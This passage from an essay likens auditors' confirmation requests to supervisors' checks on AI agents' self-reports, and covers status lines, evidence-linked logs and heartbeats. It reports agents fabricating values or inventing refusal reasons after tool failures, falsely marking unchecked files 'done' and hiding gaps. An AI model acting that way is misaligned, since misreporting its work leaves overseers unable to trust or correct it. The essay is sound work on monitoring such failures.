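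The same customers did the same checking in both cases. The positive requests help because they show the auditor which 60 balances still need work. In the release adopting the standard, PCAOB (2023) explains that it distrusts non-replies to negative requests because the customer may have read the letter and agreed, or may never have received or opened it.

Under AS 2310, negative requests alone are therefore never enough. They can contribute alongside other audit work, for example if

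- the auditor has assessed the risk of a serious error as low and has good evidence that the company's own controls work,
- the balances are many, small and alike, or
- the auditor has a sound reason to expect few disagreements.

These examples mostly describe work where failures are already rare or a missed error does little harm. An auditor can count non-replies as evidence when that evidence is least needed, much as an agent's silence looks most reliable when the agent rarely fails.

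The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the rules for audits of other US companies, and its standard AU-C 505 has been more permissive. A user in the forum thread *Discrepancy Wiley Professional Literature vs. AICPA* quotes it as allowing auditors to use negative requests as the only direct test of a balance if four conditions all hold. Three resemble the PCAOB's examples. The fourth, a condition on reporting recall, is that the auditor knows of no reason why recipients would disregard the letters. The Australian standard-setter, AUASB, uses nearly the same wording. AICPA's *SAS 150* (2026), issued in July, amends AU-C 505. It sets new conditions for negative requests and applies to periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations*.

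While drafting that change, the AICPA's board asked whether negative requests were still appropriate as the sole procedure, or whether auditors should have to combine them with other procedures. RSM (2025), a large accounting firm, replied, "Agree, with no further comments." That reply doesn't show which option RSM preferred. A badly worded row in an agent's report form would produce equally ambiguous replies.

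A non-reply can also be better evidence against one kind of error than another. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* gives the example of bank customers, who are more likely to object if a letter understates their balance than if it overstates it. Their silence is therefore useful evidence against understatement but poor evidence against overstatement. Similarly, if an agent flags crashes but seldom flags omissions, its silence is poor evidence that nothing was omitted.

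### What supervisors can copy from auditors

When a positive request gets no reply, AS 2310 requires the auditor to follow up. If there is still no reply, the auditor has to find other evidence, such as a later payment or a shipping document. A supervisor can treat a blank row the same way, by asking once more and then opening the file.

People who are required to answer may do so without checking. Suppose 20 of the 60 customers who would have thrown the letter away sign it unread because they have to reply, and two of their balances are wrong. The auditor then has 56 agreements, two of them (3.6%) false. To discourage this, an auditor can send a blank form, which leaves out the balance and asks the customer to fill it in. According to the PCAOB standard, blank forms may give more reliable evidence but also fewer replies, because they take more effort.

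For the logging job, a blank form would ask "Which line of each file calls the new function?" instead of "Does each file call the new function?" An agent that never added the call would have to notice the omission, leave the row blank, or invent a line number, which a short program could catch.

The option "not checked" is useful even when the agent uses it imperfectly. In the first worked example, 815 of 1,000 runs were silent, and 150 of the silent runs had failed. Suppose the agent, given the new option, marks something as not checked in 125 of those 815 runs, and 60 of the 125 failed. The supervisor now has 690 silent runs with a 13% failure rate and 125 runs with a 48% failure rate that are worth checking first.

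Auditors also select the items to confirm, send the requests themselves and receive the replies directly. Similarly, the supervisor should draw up the list of 15 files, because a list written by the agent may leave out the file it forgot. If subagents did the work, their answers should go directly to the supervisor, because the main agent may drop some if it relays them.

The analogy overstates the reliability of an agent's report on its own work, which is closer to a company vouching for its own accounts. Confirmation works because the customer is outside the company and has separate records. AS 2310 treats such evidence as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

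### Giving the agent a way to report failure

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a required answer at a single step of an agent's work, when a tool gives it nothing usable. The study used 1,024 requests, across 16 invented company systems, for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a particular account. The agent had to call the tool, which returned the same useless result on every retry. In two of the eight types of failure, the tool reported an error, and in the other six it reported "ok" but the value was missing, garbled, blacked out, out of date or cut off.

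An AI judge then classified an answer as honest if it reported that the lookup had failed, and as dishonest if it gave a value the tool hadn't supplied or refused for an invented reason, such as having no access to account balances. The main results cover the 688 requests within the tool's stated purpose, because the reason given for refusing the others could be true.

| Instructions to the agent | Dishonest answers |
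|---|---|
| No instruction about tool results | 10.2% |
| Base the answer on the tool's result | 14.1% |
| Standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents | 24.7% |
| Base the answer on the result, and check it | 6.5% |
| Check the result (no instruction to base the answer on it) | 4.5% |
| Base the answer on the result, and first write a status line | 0.9% |

(The CrewAI figure comes from a somewhat different procedure, so it is only roughly comparable.)

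The status line had to read "OK" or "FAILED". Sethi and colleagues' three-sentence addition to the prompt reduced dishonest answers from 97 to 6. The relative drop was smaller when they added it to the standard prompts of three frameworks. Dishonest answers fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI (on half of the systems), from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents.

Sethi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the named failure state. The other instructions told the agent to check the result but gave it no approved alternative to answering. This is plausible, and none of the nine frameworks they examined tells an agent what to do when a tool fails. But the added text also listed the kinds of result that count as failures, including blacked-out and unreadable values, and that list may explain part of the improvement.

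The type of failure mattered even more than the prompt. When instructed to rely on the tool, the agent was never dishonest if the tool returned an error, but it was dishonest 45.3% of the time if the tool returned "ok" with a blacked-out value. Sethi and colleagues therefore suggest changing the tools so that they always return an error when a result is unusable. A team that can do this may need the status line less.

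Every lookup in the study failed, so the results can't show how often the status line produces false flags. An agent that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. If 100 of 1,000 lookups returned nothing usable, the study's figures suggest that the status line would prevent about 13 dishonest answers. If it also led the agent to write "FAILED" after 5% of the good lookups, it would add 45 false flags. That may still be a good trade for medical results but not for stock levels.

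The evidence is narrow in other ways too. Sethi and colleagues tested the status line on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current ones. Three other models, tested without the status line, showed the same basic problem. The judge came from the same model family as the agent, and one person checked 30 of its labels. A failed lookup is also easier to recognise than a missing function call, because the useless result is in the agent's context.

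When agents left out the status line, 46–49% of their answers contained an invented value. A missing line was therefore a serious warning, and a simple text search can find it. A supervisor who requires a status line should treat its absence as a non-reply, not as "OK".

A separate report on shortfalls, such as OpenAI's confessions, applies the same idea to the whole job. If that report lists no problems, it should mean more than an ordinary summary that mentions none, because the agent has had to consider what went wrong. But the request has to be specific. In the file reviews, most agents that left gaps didn't disclose them even when asked to describe their scope. A request to go through the supervisor's own list of requirements is harder to satisfy with a general assurance. In a long run, it would also make sense to ask at the end of each stage, before a compaction can remove the agent's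 notes about a problem.

### Linking claims to the record

A status line is still only the agent's claim. A stricter format requires the agent to link each claim to its evidence. In the logging job, the agent could mark the fifteenth file "done" only by linking to the log entry created when that file was triggered. That entry wouldn't exist if the file never called the function.

Researchers have proposed several such systems. In *Actions with Receipts* (2026), each claim comes with a "receipt" containing a reference to where the agent made the claim, a list of the evidence, a record of the run and the version of the sources. An auditing program accepts the receipt only if it can rebuild every part from stored records and the parts agree.

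*Soei* (2026), a system for teams of coding agents, stores events in order and gives each entry a hash, a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits an entry, every hash after it stops matching. The system then builds a map connecting agents, files, claims and proofs, so that a reader can trace a statement back to the raw events. The map includes a confidence score for each connection the system has inferred.

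Hashes reveal altered entries, but not a missing end of the log. As *Bounded Loops* (2026) explains, a log that stops early looks exactly like a complete log of a shorter run. To tell them apart, the supervisor needs a separate record of how many entries there should be. The checking program in *Bounded Loops* therefore reports separately on whether the log is internally consistent, whether its latest hash matches a copy kept elsewhere, and whether it covers every attempt the agent claims to have made. If the program can't tell, it reports an error. Otherwise, it would turn missing evidence into "a passing build step". A supervisor makes the same mistake when it reads a crashed subagent's silence as success.

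*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that even the most tamper-resistant logs can prove that a message existed at a certain time, but not that it is true. A person or program still has to judge whether the linked evidence supports the claim. FaithDetector, the most accurate such program described earlier, missed 13% of the unfaithful claims.

The evidence should also come from somewhere other than the agent. RSM's letter describes a similar problem in auditing. If an outside firm keeps a company's only records, that firm's confirmation is "merely a statement of what is reflected in the records", and auditors can't rely on it alone. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an AI writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The developer then has to check whether the tests capture the request, which may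 be as much work as reading the code. It is better to name the evidence before the work starts, such as an existing test or a log entry produced by the finished software.

Reports that link each claim to evidence also need a list of items. An agent that leaves out one of 15 files makes no claim about it, so no link is visibly missing. If the supervisor's list has a row for each file, the omission is easy to see because that row is empty.

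Such records can contain passwords and customers' data, which makes them harder to keep. *Soei* protects private data by storing hashes instead of the contents, but someone must then keep the original files for a reader to inspect. In *Bounded Loops*, a team has to remove private data before the program computes the hashes. Deleting a single entry later would make the log look tampered with, so the team has to keep or delete whole runs.

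### Checking that the channel works

A well-designed report doesn't help if it never arrives, and the simplest safeguard is to count the results. If a main agent assigns 15 tasks, its report should account for all 15, including any that crashed or were still running. For long jobs, engineers often use a *heartbeat*, a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals. If an agent should send one every minute and ten minutes pass without any, the supervisor knows that the lack of reported problems is not evidence that the work is going well.

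A heartbeat should be sent through the same channel as the flags, because a separate program could keep reporting that the computer is running after the agent's messages have stopped getting through. A display that reads "Last message received at 14:05" is less likely to suggest that the work is fine than a green "OK" light like the one in the 1992 monitoring experiment.

The number of flags can also reveal a broken channel. According to the AUASB's guidance, unexpectedly few or many replies may be a sign of fraud. The agent in the first worked example flags 18.5% of its runs, so the chance that any given 15 consecutive runs contain no flags is about 4.6%. For an agent that flags only 2% of its runs, about 150 consecutive silent runs would be equally surprising.

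Such a streak is a reason to test the channel, but it doesn't prove that the channel has failed, because over 1,000 runs the first agent would produce eight or nine streaks of at least 15 silent runs by chance. The supervisor can test the channel by giving the agent a small job that is certain to fail visibly, such as editing a file that doesn't exist, and seeing whether a flag arrives. If it does, the agent can report an obvious failure and the message gets through, but the agent might still not notice a missing function call.

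### False assurances and routine caveats

Critics of required answers object that agents may give false ones, which could be worse than silence. A supervisor might wonder about a fifteenth file that the report doesn't mention, but may not question an entry that reads "File 15: done". The file reviews showed that agents do make such claims falsely, and customers sometimes sign auditors' letters without checking them.

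The earlier formula for the net effect of self-reports shows how much this could matter. Without self-reports, the supervisor in that example catches 60% of the failures the agent would flag and 40% of the ones it would not. With an exceptions-only report, those rates become 80% and 25%. If the agent flags half of its failures, self-reporting raises the share found by 2.5 percentage points. Now suppose a required form gets the agent to flag 60% of its failures, but the explicit "done" lowers the supervisor's catch rate on silent failures to 10%. Self-reporting then produces no gain. If the form gets the agent to flag 80%, the gain is 10 points even with the lower catch rate.

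A program can check a specific claim, such as "Opened 15 of 15 files", against the record of the agent's actions, even if nobody suspects a problem. This works well for claims about what the agent opened or ran. It works less well for claims such as "this file handles refunds correctly", for which the supervisor should ask for linked evidence or do without the answer.

Another objection is that if a form always asks for doubts, the agent may always supply some, and readers will learn to skip them, just as false alarms make people slower to act on real ones. A form with many rows makes this worse. If the agent wrongly flags 1% of correct files, 14% of its reports on 15 correct files will contain at least one false flag, and if it wrongly flags 10%, 79% will.

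A flag on one row takes less time to investigate than a vague warning about the whole job, because the developer only has to open one file. Supervisors can also keep general limitations out of the report and accept a flag only if it names the item, the problem and a way to settle it. They would accept "File 15: function defined, no call found" but not "some edge cases may need review." An agent with a real but vague doubt may then leave it out, so the form should have a separate place for doubts.

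How people respond to a report matters as much as what the agent writes, but the evidence on their responses is uneven. The studies with simulated flights and prescriptions tested exceptions-only warnings on people. The closest test of linked evidence is by Irons and colleagues, who compared source passages with AI explanations. Todkar tested only general disclaimers. The studies of the status line and of confessions didn't include a supervisor who had to decide whether to accept the work.

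A team that already measures what share of past failures its reviewers catch could compare formats the same way, by giving some reviewers the ordinary summary, some the 15 rows, and some the rows with linked evidence.
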